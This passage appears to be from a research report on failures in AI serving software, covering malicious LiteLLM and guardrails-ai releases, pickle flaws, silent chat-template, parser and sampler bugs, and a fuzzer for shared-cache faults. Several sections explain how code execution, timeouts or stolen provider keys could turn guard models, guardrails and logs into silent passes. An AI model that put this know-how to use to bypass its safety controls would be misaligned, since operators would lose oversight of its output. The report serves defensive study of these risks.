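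The disclosure of one flaw in Log4j exposed a huge number of unrelated products at once, and attackers were exploiting the flaw widely within days. The first fix was incomplete, so many organisations had to patch again before the end of the month.

ShadowMQ was less dangerous in this respect, because a question typed into a chatbot never arrived at the vulnerable port as a pickle. But it was harder to trace, because a copied function has no package name or version number to search for. In 2021, organisations could search their systems for files named Log4j, even if many copies were buried inside other products. A repaired Log4j could also go into every product that used it, whereas each of the six ShadowMQ projects had to discover the problem and write its own fix. vLLM's change of default engine didn't fix the copies in SGLang and Modular Max.

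The closest equivalent to Log4Shell in AI serving would be a flaw that an ordinary request could trigger in a library that many engines share. Some recent flaws have one of these properties. One of CERT/CC's six SGLang flaws from July meant that the address of an image in a chat request could make the server read its own files or contact internal services. A vLLM flaw, repaired in version 0.30.0, let one badly formed request crash the engine if it used LMCache's multiprocess mode. An outsider might be able to send either request through a public service if the gateway passed it on unchanged. But each flaw affected only one engine, and vLLM's only stopped the service. PyTorch's model-loading flaw was in a library that many engines share, but only a malicious model file could trigger it.

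An attacker who can publish a malicious version of a package does not need an open port or an unusual request, because operators install the harmful code themselves.

### What code execution could do to safety controls

CERT/CC warns that an attacker who runs code through SGLang might take over the whole machine, move on to other machines, steal data or shut down the service. It doesn't mention safety controls, and there is no public report of anyone using a ShadowMQ flaw to disable one. The likely effects on safety controls have to be inferred from how the software is built.

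Whether an intruder can tamper with a safety control depends largely on where the control runs. In LMCache's official containers before version 0.5.6, an intruder's code would have run as root. This wouldn't automatically give access to the whole machine, because a container normally isolates a program from the rest of it. But if a guard model or an activation probe ran in the same container, or if the container had wide access to the machine, the intruder could make the control report that every request was harmless. Failing closed would not help, because the control's reply would look valid.

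Someone who altered the cached state of the shop's standing instructions might also change how the assistant behaves in many conversations, without changing the text that the gateway filters and logs. Doing this precisely would be difficult, and clumsy changes would more likely produce nonsense that the shop would notice.

Controls on other machines should hold up better. A filter at a separate gateway would still check every answer that passed through it, and the shop's own application would still refuse a refund above 50 euros no matter what tool call the compromised server sent. To disable these controls, the intruder would have to break into those machines too. In vLLM's old engine, an attacker who controlled the main machine in a group running one model could use the pickle flaw to take over the rest. A guard model on a separate cluster would not be exposed to that particular attack.

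An attack can also start at the gateway. Shriki describes a flaw in a LiteLLM feature that lets operators write guardrails as code. A logged-in user could exploit it to run their own code as root. Nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found on the public internet accepted a default master key or required no login. Such code could change the guardrails for every model behind the gateway, so using different engines for the assistant and the guard model would give no protection.

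The real attacks that Oligo and Shriki mention were motivated by money. In a campaign called ShadowRay, intruders installed cryptocurrency miners on other people's graphics processors. Shriki describes the usual worry about exposed gateways as "LLMjacking", in which someone uses stolen credentials to run model requests at the owner's expense. Neither kind of attacker needs to tamper with the guardrails on the victim's other traffic, and one who wants to go unnoticed has some reason to leave them alone.

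## Malicious releases of gateways and guardrail libraries

In a malicious release, the attacker tampers with a package where users get it, and the users' own installation tools fetch the altered version. The attacker doesn't have to find and reach machines running a flawed version, as they would to exploit an ordinary flaw.

A malicious release endangers operators who update in its first hours, whereas the pickle flaws in SGLang and vLLM endangered those who were slow to update. An operator who waits a day may never receive the malicious release. In Rausand and Lundteigen's terms, the root cause is usually a stolen password or key, and the coupling factor is the habit of installing the newest version.

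In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM in March, of the guardrail library guardrails-ai in May, and of LiteLLM again in October.

### March: LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8

The March attack came through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that LiteLLM's automated build system ran on the company's code. A group known as TeamPCP had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI credentials, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026).

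Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, write in *Security Townhall Updates* that a scanner could get at those credentials because all the build steps ran in one shared environment, where the long-lived passwords for publishing releases were stored. LiteLLM also hadn't pinned Trivy to a particular version, so it installed the malicious scanner in much the same way as its users later installed the malicious LiteLLM.

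On 24 March the attackers uploaded two versions straight to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's release process. Version 1.82.7 had malicious code in the gateway's main server file. Version 1.82.8 added a .pth file, which Python processes every time it starts, so the code also ran in programs unrelated to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the code looked for environment variables (where operators often keep passwords), keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. It encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain that resembled LiteLLM's own.

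FutureSearch, a company that sells AI research agents, was the first to report the malware to PyPI. *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that if the code found Kubernetes credentials, it read every secret in the cluster and tried to install a backdoor on each machine. The package had arrived as an indirect dependency of an MCP plugin in a code editor. FutureSearch noticed the malware only because a bug made each copy start another until the machine crashed. Without the bug, the theft might well have gone on for longer.

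Many other companies could have received LiteLLM in the same indirect way. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions.

Operators who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because LiteLLM builds that image from a fixed list of package versions. Customers of its hosted service, people who installed from the source code on GitHub, and anyone on version 1.82.6 or earlier who didn't upgrade that day were also unaffected.

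### How long the March releases were available

Published accounts differ on how long users could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC; FutureSearch at 46 minutes; and Snyk at about three hours. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives "at least two hours". PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when the registry blocked further downloads.

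The two short figures don't fit PyPI's timeline. PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which is just before noon counting from 10:39. LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended more than half an hour earlier. It isn't clear where the short figures come from. PyPI's figure is the best one to use because PyPI runs the registry and imposed the quarantine itself. By that figure, the exposure ended at about 13:11. LiteLLM also tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, but that is the time by which PyPI had deleted the packages.

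The download counts also differ. FutureSearch counted 47,000 downloads in its 46 minutes, and PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the longer period. PyPI compared its count with LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute and concluded that 40 to 50% of all installations fetched the newest version automatically.

These numbers support the third premise, that faults reach many users close together, better than the ShadowMQ flaws do. For two and a half hours, nearly half of all new LiteLLM installations received the same malicious code. But gateways that were already running kept the version they had. Only machines that installed the package in that period were at risk, and many of them were probably developers' computers and automated test machines, not gateways handling customers' requests.

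### May: guardrails-ai and Mistral's software kit

On 11 May, researchers at Aikido Security discovered a campaign called "Mini Shai-Hulud". According to LiteLLM's summary of their findings, the attackers had published malicious versions of more than 170 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, and of two packages on PyPI. The affected software included TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications; version 2.4.6 of Mistral AI's software kit for Python; and version 0.10.1 of guardrails-ai, which developers use to check a model's inputs and outputs.

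The malicious guardrails-ai release is the case closest to the concern about safety controls, because the package was itself a guardrail. The malicious code in Mistral's kit ran when a program imported it. Code that ran this way in a guardrail library would share a process with the checks and could change a "block" to a "pass" before the application received the result. There is no report that the guardrails-ai release did this.

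The campaign also shows that packages can fail together without sharing any code. A company might reach a Mistral model through Mistral's kit and check the answers with guardrails-ai. The two come from separate suppliers, and a dependency graph might show no connection, yet one group of attackers compromised both at about the same time. According to PyPI, this kind of attack can spread when malware steals registry passwords from developers' machines and attackers use them to publish malicious versions of those developers' packages, which then steal more passwords. In March, the Trivy compromise had led to malicious releases of both LiteLLM and an unrelated package, telnyx.

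LiteLLM itself escaped the May campaign because it doesn't use Mistral's kit. It sends requests to Mistral's service directly over the web.

### October: a genuine signature on a malicious release

The October attack began with a mistake in May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public GitHub repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents write code and submit it for review. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

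Wang (2026) recounts in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* that an attacker used the key to get into the agent system on 10 October. The agents had been given a GitHub login token to submit their code. It belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so whoever held it could change any of the company's repositories. The attacker then used LiteLLM's automated jobs to extract other secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.

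A LiteLLM release normally needs an engineer to start it and a second approval from an account that works only on a physical device in the company's office. That week LiteLLM had relaxed the rule to release fixes more often, so any two engineers could publish. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious copy of the code, failed to get the change approved, and used the owner's token to override the protection. The attacker then started the release as one engineer and approved it as the other. Wang points out that the owner's token would also have been enough to remove the two-person rule, though this would have been easier to spot.

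After March, LiteLLM separated its build steps, began replacing long-lived passwords and started signing its container images. A signature lets users check that an image came from LiteLLM. Dholakia and Jaff had expected signing to protect users even if someone used stolen registry passwords to publish a release. Signing didn't protect them in October, because LiteLLM's own release system built and signed the malicious version.

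Comparing the package with the public code would have revealed the tampering. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, reports that the security company SafeDep did this and found an extra line in a build file that copied a folder of malware into the finished package. The source archive that LiteLLM published alongside the package did not contain the folder, so the extra line would have been the only sign of tampering to someone who read only that archive.

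The release appeared at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, 4:40 a.m. in California. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00. Users could install it from PyPI until 13:23, for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. The container images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them.

The malware had two parts, and both ran whenever any Python program started on the machine. One collected much the same credentials as in March, along with browser passwords and the model providers' keys from the gateway's database. The other was a backdoor that contacted the attacker's server every hour, then downloaded and ran any code it found there.

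The official container images were safe in March, but this time they were malicious too. Container images have tags, labels that the publisher can move to a newer version at any time. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, lists "latest" and "main-stable" among the tags that pointed to the malicious image. An operator who had chosen the stable version out of caution could receive the malware the next time a server fetched its image. Customers on LiteLLM's private enterprise release and anyone who stayed on an earlier version were unaffected.

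### What is known of the consequences

FutureSearch says that it suffered minimal damage in March and that no user data leaked. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, has linked a breach of its systems to the March compromise of LiteLLM. OpenAI reported that the TanStack compromise in May affected two of its employees. TanStack is a tool for building web applications, so that incident shows that AI companies are exposed to malicious packages, but it does not show a failure in the software that serves their models.

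The full extent of the damage is hard to establish, because stolen credentials keep working until someone cancels them. LiteLLM's master key had been exposed for more than four months before the attacker used it. A company that installed a malicious version on a test machine in March and never noticed could still be at risk.

### Whether the releases weakened safety controls

The malicious releases offer little direct support for the fourth premise, that shared faults weaken controls rather than merely stopping the service. The attackers were after credentials, and neither LiteLLM nor the researchers who examined the code report that it switched off a filter, changed a guardrail's settings or deleted a log.

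An attacker could also have used the October backdoor to send a gateway any code, including code that made it skip its guardrails. Some of LiteLLM's guardrails run directly on the gateway, according to LiteLLM's *v1.81.14*, so an intruder there could alter the checks themselves. Remote guardrails such as Gray Swan's and Palo Alto's run elsewhere, but the gateway controls whether they are called and how their results are used. An operator who pays for both to get two independent checks therefore still depends on a single gateway. If an attacker controls it, both checks fail together, and the log that might have revealed the problem can no longer be trusted.

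Controls on other machines should be more secure, as they should be against an intruder in a serving framework. These include the classifiers that a commercial provider runs on the traffic it receives. The shop's refund limit would be less secure if it were enforced on the gateway's machine, because the malware ran in every Python program there.

An attacker who steals a company's key to a model provider can also bypass the company's controls without altering them, by sending requests straight to the provider, past the gateway's filters and logs. Wang notes that the October attacker mainly looked for such keys while searching LiteLLM's internal systems. This misuse, called LLMjacking, is limited only by the provider's own safeguards, but the company's controls still protect its customers.

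Replacing stolen credentials can also disable a guardrail by accident. After a theft like this, a company has to replace every password and key on the machine, which may include the ones for its guardrails. Gray Swan's guardrail fails open by default on LiteLLM, so an operator who cancelled the old key and forgot to enter the new one might run without the guardrail, and only log entries would show it. Thousands of operators could be replacing keys in the same week.

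An ordinary bug from March shows how closely a gateway ties these functions together. If an operator's custom guardrail returned the whole request along with its verdict, LiteLLM copied the request into its logs, where anyone with access could read the caller's password or key in plain text. LiteLLM rated the bug high severity.

### A routine update that disabled a control

The best evidence that an update can silently disable a control comes from a LiteLLM release that was not malicious. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM made us accidentally make our product free for a week* (2026) recounts how the company upgraded its gateway in June and accidentally stopped charging customers for six and a half days.

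FutureSearch tagged every request to show which customer to bill. As a security measure, LiteLLM version 1.83.10 began removing such tags unless an administrator had allowed them, because a caller could use false tags to reach restricted models or charge another team. The models kept answering and LiteLLM reported every request as successful, but FutureSearch's billing program found no tags and charged no one. In the last 24 hours before anyone noticed, the gateway handled 74,636 requests that cost FutureSearch about $1,500 and could not be billed to customers.

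LiteLLM had listed the change in its release notes and wrote a warning to the log each time it removed a tag, but FutureSearch overlooked both. Its alarms were set to go off when spending rose too fast, not when it fell to zero. An engineer finally found the problem because a cost chart was empty.

A guardrail could fail in the same way if it depended on information that the gateway had started to remove, although this fault affected billing rather than a safety control and did harm only in a particular setup. A guardrail failure might also be harder to notice. FutureSearch could compare its providers' bills with its own records, but a company whose filter has stopped blocking anything may think that its users are behaving well.

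LiteLLM had removed the measure from its main code three weeks before the upgrade, but FutureSearch had chosen an older line of releases, partly because the malicious release in March had made it wary of new ones.

### Flaws in LiteLLM itself

Attackers can also get into a gateway without a malicious release, through flaws like the one Shriki found in LiteLLM's feature for writing guardrails as code. LiteLLM has disclosed several other flaws this year.

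CVE-2026-42208 was a flaw in the step where LiteLLM checks a caller's key. It allowed SQL injection, in which the database runs text from a caller as a command. That database can hold the providers' keys. A second flaw could let an outsider reach the gateway's management functions without logging in, by putting a false value in the part of a web request that names the server. This worked only under three conditions, and version 1.84.0 fixed it. A third flaw, in the support for one kind of login token, also let callers bypass the login, but LiteLLM leaves that support off by default.

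LiteLLM inherited one flaw from Anthropic's software kit for MCP, which could start a program on the gateway's machine using any command it was given. OX Security published an advisory about the flaw in April. An attacker needed a valid key to exploit it in LiteLLM. Any other product that passed outsiders' commands to the same kit could have had the same problem.

After the March attack, LiteLLM advised users to go back to version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to move to a later release that it had verified. The first clean release, 1.83.0, came out on 30 March. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 had the SQL injection flaw, which was present from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. An operator who followed the advice and stayed on either version avoided the malware but still had a serious flaw.

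After the October attack, LiteLLM announced a private registry for fixes to its most severe flaws. Publishing a fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and LiteLLM says AI agents can now use that information to attack users before they upgrade. Organisations with access to the registry will get these fixes first, and LiteLLM will publish them for everyone later. Other users will run the flawed version for longer, but attackers will have less information about the flaw during that time.

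## Silent errors in chat templates, tokenizers, parsers and samplers

FutureSearch's billing failure needed no attacker and set off no alarm, and serving frameworks have the same kind of fault. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 90 examples from public bug reports about vLLM and SGLang. In one, vLLM mishandled the limit on how much earlier text some layers of Google's Gemma 3 model can use. The model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by nearly 30%, but its answers stayed fluent. It added up a $29 food order line by line and got $100. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before they found the cause.

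Gu and colleagues studied the 70 errors that developers had resolved. Mistakes in the framework's logic made up about 31% of the causes, mistakes in the code or settings for a particular model, including its chat template, made up 26%, and mistakes in kernels made up 25%. The other 19% came from rounding in low-precision arithmetic, without any programming mistake. In about half of the cases, developers compared the output with another framework's to track down the fault.

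The researchers found these reports by searching for words such as "accuracy" and "garbage". Their collection therefore shows how serving faults lower the quality of answers, but not how often such faults change what a model refuses. It also leaves out any error nobody noticed. An earlier study, *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), found 12 bugs in which an engine split text into the wrong tokens. These bugs were the leading cause of faults in handling input and output. In one, llama.cpp split the word "china" incorrectly.

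### Kimi K2 on vLLM 0.11.0

Kimi K2 is an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot, known for its skill with tools. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a contributor running Moonshot's 4,000-request test of the model on vLLM 0.11.0. On Moonshot's own service, the model had made 1,286 tool calls, all valid. On vLLM it made 248, of which 218 were valid. Nearly all the requests completed normally, so an operator who watched only for failed requests would have seen nothing wrong.

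Most of the loss came from prompts that lacked the marker that opens the assistant's turn. vLLM builds a prompt by calling a function that comes with the model's tokenizer, and the setting `add_generation_prompt` makes this function add the marker at the end. For security reasons, vLLM passes on only the settings that the function names explicitly. Kimi's function accepted this one through a catch-all for extra settings, so vLLM dropped it. The prompt then ended after the user's message, and the model tended to continue the conversation in plain text instead of answering or calling a tool. The contributor found the fault by building the prompt outside vLLM and sending vLLM the finished text, which made most of the failures disappear.

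The next fault involved empty messages. When an assistant calls a tool, it often writes no other text, so the message's content is an empty string. vLLM converted that string into a list containing one empty piece of text. Kimi's template could handle only a string, so it copied the list into the prompt in programming notation, including the brackets.

vLLM's parser also discarded some valid tool calls. Kimi K2 normally labels each call with an identifier such as `functions.search:2`, but it sometimes wrote just `search:2`, often because the conversation contained identifiers that another system had made. The parser rejected these calls because the identifier had no full stop. Moonshot's service avoids this by rewriting the identifiers in the conversation history before the model reads them.

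Moonshot fixed the two prompt faults by updating the files it publishes with the model, and the contributor also proposed changes to vLLM. An operator who downloaded the model before the update would have kept the old template even after installing a newer vLLM.

After the repairs, the number of valid calls rose more than fourfold. A table in the post lists 1,007 valid and 318 invalid calls, while the post's text gives 971 and 316. The totals differ (1,325 and 1,287), so the figures probably come from separate runs. In both, about a quarter of the calls were still invalid.

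Some of these were calls to tools that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator mentioned earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's service prevents this with its "Enforcer", which restricts the model, token by token, to the tools declared in the request. vLLM had no equivalent. The gap between 218 and 1,286 therefore reflects the Enforcer, which isn't part of the published weights, as well as faults in the server. A shop that moved from Moonshot's service to its own server would have lost that control without warning. If the shop had withdrawn the refund tool from a conversation, the model might still have called it, and only a check in the shop's own application would have stopped the refund.

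*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) measured the effect of a similar restriction on a small Llama model. In 22 of 100 programming tasks, the model called a function from the task instead of the testing tool it had been given. With vLLM's strict setting, which constrains the output as the model writes it, the wrong calls fell to zero and solved tasks rose from 44 to 61.

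The gap has since narrowed. vLLM constrains Kimi K3's tool calls with the XGrammar library. According to MLC's *XGrammar-2* (2026), SGLang and TensorRT-LLM have also integrated the library's format for describing such calls. This makes constrained tool calling easier to get, but an error in XGrammar could now weaken it in all three engines.

The missing marker is a bigger safety concern than the lost tool calls. It belongs between the user's text and the reply, and template markers in that position strongly influenced refusals in the small models that Leong and colleagues studied. Kimi K2 might have refused fewer harmful requests without the marker, but the test covered only tool calls.

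A guard model from another family could have kept working on the same server while the assistant failed, because the fault affected only models whose template function accepted the setting through a catch-all parameter. But it affected every organisation that ran this version of the model on this version of vLLM.

### Moonshot's checks on other vendors

Many companies host Kimi models for customers, and Moonshot built the test to compare them. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports two measures. One is the share of tool calls that are valid, meaning that they fit the format the request specified. The other is how well a vendor's copy agrees with Moonshot's service about when to call a tool. If P is the share of the vendor's calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R is the share of Moonshot's calls that the vendor also made, the score is:

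F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The repaired vLLM had a precision of 82% and a recall of 85%, for an F1 of 84%. Moonshot's own service scores about the same when Moonshot compares repeated runs of it, because the model's output is partly random. The template repairs therefore seem to have fully restored the model's decisions about whether to call a tool, leaving invalid calls as the remaining problem.

The latest vendor comparison in the verifier's repository dates from 15 November 2025. These are some of the results for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2:

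| Service | Tool calls made | Valid calls | Agreement with Moonshot (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 1,274 | 100% | reference |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76% | at least 80% |
| SGLang | 1,269 | 73% | at least 80% |
| Together | 1,266 | 72% | at least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 70% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84% | 51% |

Both measures are needed because Groq's copy of the model made only valid calls but often differed from Moonshot's in when it made them.

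vLLM, SGLang and four hosting companies all fell between 72% and 76% on validity, while six outside vendors reached at least 99.7%. This looks like a shared fault, but vLLM and SGLang have separate parsers. A more likely explanation is that the six services in the lower group all lacked a constraint on the model's output, which Moonshot advises vendors to add. If so, an operator who switched from vLLM to SGLang would have gained nothing. For the later Kimi K2 Thinking model, the two engines were further apart, at 87% for vLLM and 96% for SGLang.

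Moonshot has since released a broader test, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, alongside its K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that users kept reporting odd benchmark scores, and that many of these came from wrong sampler settings. The company now enforces the right settings on its own service, but it found that results from other vendors still differed widely. The new verifier has six checks:

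- a preliminary check that the service enforces the required sampler settings
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
- MMMU Pro, which tests how the service prepares images for the model
- AIME 2025, a set of mathematics problems whose long answers bring out errors in the key-value cache and losses from compressing the weights
- the tool-call test from the older verifier
- SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks for agents, which Moonshot has not released as part of the package

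The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. Moonshot has published reference scores for its own service (91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on MMMU Pro) and promised a public leaderboard of vendors. It also gives vendors early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do.

Moonshot competes with the vendors it tests, so its results call for some caution. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) cites an independent evaluation by Andon Labs that also found better tool calling on the official service. More important here, none of the six checks measures refusals, guard models or resistance to misuse, so a vendor could pass all of them with a fault that made the model less safe.

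### Tool calls that nobody sees

A mismatch between a template and a parser can hide a model's tool calls. Wang and Sang ran Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on vLLM 0.27.1 with the template and parser that the documentation for its model family recommends. On 200 test requests, vLLM reported no tool calls and no errors, yet 166 of the responses contained a tool call in a form the parser didn't recognise. vLLM still reported no tool calls when they replaced only the template or only the parser, but it reported 196 when they replaced both.

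Wang and Sang replayed 4,254 responses and found none that the parser had wrongly rejected under its own rules. The template and the parser each worked as designed but were built for different formats.

The same mismatch made vLLM miss more calls from larger models. In 100 programming tasks, vLLM missed no recognisable calls from the smallest of five Qwen2.5-Coder models and about 80 from the largest. In 115 simulated retail tasks, the 7B model, acting as a customer-service agent, wrote 789 messages with call-like text that vLLM ignored. After the repair, 636 calls ran.

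The study was about ability, but the same fault could also mislead a safety test. Suppose a developer tests whether a model will try to make a forbidden payment by counting the payments that the parser reports. A model that tried every time, but in a format the parser didn't recognise, would get a perfect score. If someone later corrected the parser, the attempts would start to succeed, even though the model hadn't changed.

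Gateways can also corrupt tool calls. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in AI serving software, includes a LiteLLM bug that merges simultaneous tool calls from Ollama into one corrupted string. A limit on refunds, for example, can't work reliably if the gateway has already garbled the amount.

Some faults depend on the combination of versions. Red Hat, which ships vLLM together with an API server named OGX, tested old and new versions of both in May 2026, using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a benchmark of tool calling over several turns. With both old versions, accuracy was 44.8%. Upgrading only vLLM raised it to 46.0%, upgrading only OGX lowered it to 43.6%, and upgrading both raised it to 51.4%. The 1.2-point drop might be due to chance, but the 6.6-point gain from upgrading both is much larger than the separate effects would suggest. Like Moonshot's results, these figures measure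 only quality.

### Anthropic's three serving bugs

Private serving software has silent errors too. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three overlapping bugs that lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025.

The first bug sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. From 5 August, these requests went to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). About 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period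 had at least one message misrouted.

The other two bugs arose on TPUs, Google's AI chips, in late August. In one, a misconfigured optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters and some code contained syntax errors. This bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week.

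The last bug was in the sampler. Before drawing a token, the sampler finds the candidates with the highest scores. Anthropic used a fast approximate method for this, and a fault in Google's compiler sometimes made it drop the best candidate. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause, a mismatch between 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. It affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks, and probably some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. Anthropic has switched to an exact method, which is slightly slower.

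Anthropic's use of several kinds of chip helped limit the damage. The two TPU bugs did not reach customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. The routing error did, but it affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Different chips may not be the whole explanation, since Google designs the TPUs and also runs Vertex AI. Separate settings and release schedules could also have protected these customers.

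The same variety made the bugs harder to find. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, and InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Anthropic's engineers on the resulting "confusing mix of reports that didn't point to any single cause". Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with the change in traffic that day. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind wondered publicly whether running on three kinds of hardware was worth the trouble. Willison (2025) points out that privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis by limiting engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

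Anthropic's usual evaluations, including its safety evaluations, missed the bugs. The bugs may have left refusals intact, or the tests may not have been sensitive enough to show a change. Anthropic says it missed the drop in quality because its tests weren't sensitive enough, and adds that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company now runs quality checks continuously on the systems that serve customers.

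A guard model has less chance to recover. If its verdict is a single word and the sampler drops the best candidate for that word, the verdict can change from a block to a pass. There is no evidence that this happened to Anthropic's classifiers. An activation probe runs before the sampler, so this bug would not have affected it.

Complaints about quality aren't always caused by a serving fault. When Claude Code users complained again in March and April 2026, Anthropic traced the problem to three changes in the product, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). The API and model weights were unaffected.

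### GRIEF and errors that depend on other people's requests

Some faults appear only when several requests overlap, so testing one request at a time can't reveal them. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that searches for these faults by automatically feeding a system many varied inputs to try to make it fail.

GRIEF's inputs are timed sequences of requests, including cancellations and lost connections. It runs each sequence on a live server and records response times, memory use and key-value cache events. It keeps the sequences that strain the server or produce odd behavior, then changes them by shifting the timing, adding or removing requests, or joining parts of two sequences.

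Real errors are hard to tell from ordinary variation because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. GRIEF repeats a suspicious sequence under controlled conditions with randomness turned off, and finds the first token that differs between the two answers. It then subtracts the log-probability of the original token from that of the new one, using values from the repeat run. If the original token was still among the top candidates and the difference is below a set threshold, the two tokens were nearly tied, and GRIEF attributes the change to rounding. Otherwise, it treats the change as evidence of a fault in the server.

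The researchers ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang with a very small Qwen model. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities. Developers have confirmed 10, and two have CVE numbers. The breakdown by type adds up to only 13: seven in which requests corrupted shared state or broke the separation between users, four in which one user's requests slowed everyone else's, and two crashes. Developers confirmed all seven in the first group, five in vLLM and two in SGLang.

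One of these, CVE-2026-7141, let a request reuse stale data from the key-value cache. To test how this affected answers, the researchers gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the bug. Ordinary requests did not make the answers worse, but the triggering request did. When asked how many baby outfits a woman had received, the model correctly answered 87 in all ten runs on its own, but answered 63, just as fluently, in all ten runs with the trigger.

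When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with unrelated text, the corrupted answers stayed exactly the same. An attacker could therefore disturb another customer's answer but couldn't choose what it would say. The examples don't show how often the fault would occur in normal traffic.

In one test on vLLM, eight clients normally received their first token after a median of 12 milliseconds. Then another client began sending valid requests of a particular kind, one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, the eight clients received a first token for only 16 requests, after a median of 18.8 seconds. The server reported no error and recovered as soon as the interference stopped.

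GRIEF did not test guardrails, but both kinds of fault could affect them. If a guard model shares a server with other traffic, stale cache data might change its verdict, and the gateway could not detect the change. A slowdown would be easier to detect, but a gateway that times out after 30 seconds and fails open would let requests through unchecked. This supports the fourth premise more directly than a crash of the whole service would, because delaying the guard model is enough to remove the control. The evidence covers only two engines and comes mostly from one small model.

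### How a guard model could misread text

If a serving framework loaded another model's vocabulary for a guard model, the guard would receive nonsense, and someone would probably notice. Smaller errors are harder to spot. If the tokenizer split some words unusually, the guard would receive token sequences that were rare in its training data. It might then classify most text correctly and be unreliable only where those words mattered.

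The chat template uses markers to separate the operator's policy from the text to be judged and, in a full chat, the customer's words from the assistant's. If these markers are wrong or missing, the guard may treat part of the text as instructions or attribute a violation to the wrong speaker. The template may also omit the marker that opens the model's own turn, as happened with Kimi K2. A guard might then continue the customer's message instead of giving a verdict. If the program that reads the reply blocks only when it finds the word VIOLATION, it would let every such message through.

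The guard can also work perfectly but check different text from what the assistant receives. With Kimi K2, a filter at the gateway would have received an empty message where the model received a list in programming notation.

### Evidence on refusals and guard models

No published study seems to have compared the same model's refusals, or the same guard model's accuracy, across several serving engines. The figures for Kimi K2, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss all measure the quality of answers or tool calls. The nearest evidence on safety comes from experiments that deliberately changed the sampler's settings or the prompt's format.

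Sampler settings affect refusals. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) compared greedy decoding, which always picks the top-scoring token, with sampling at a high temperature, which makes less likely tokens more common. On three sets of test prompts, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B lost about 7% to 10% of the refusals they had given under greedy decoding. A server that applied the wrong temperature could therefore weaken refusals without any change to the model. Moonshot found that wrong sampler settings were common among Kimi users, so this is a practical concern, although the size of the effect will differ between models.

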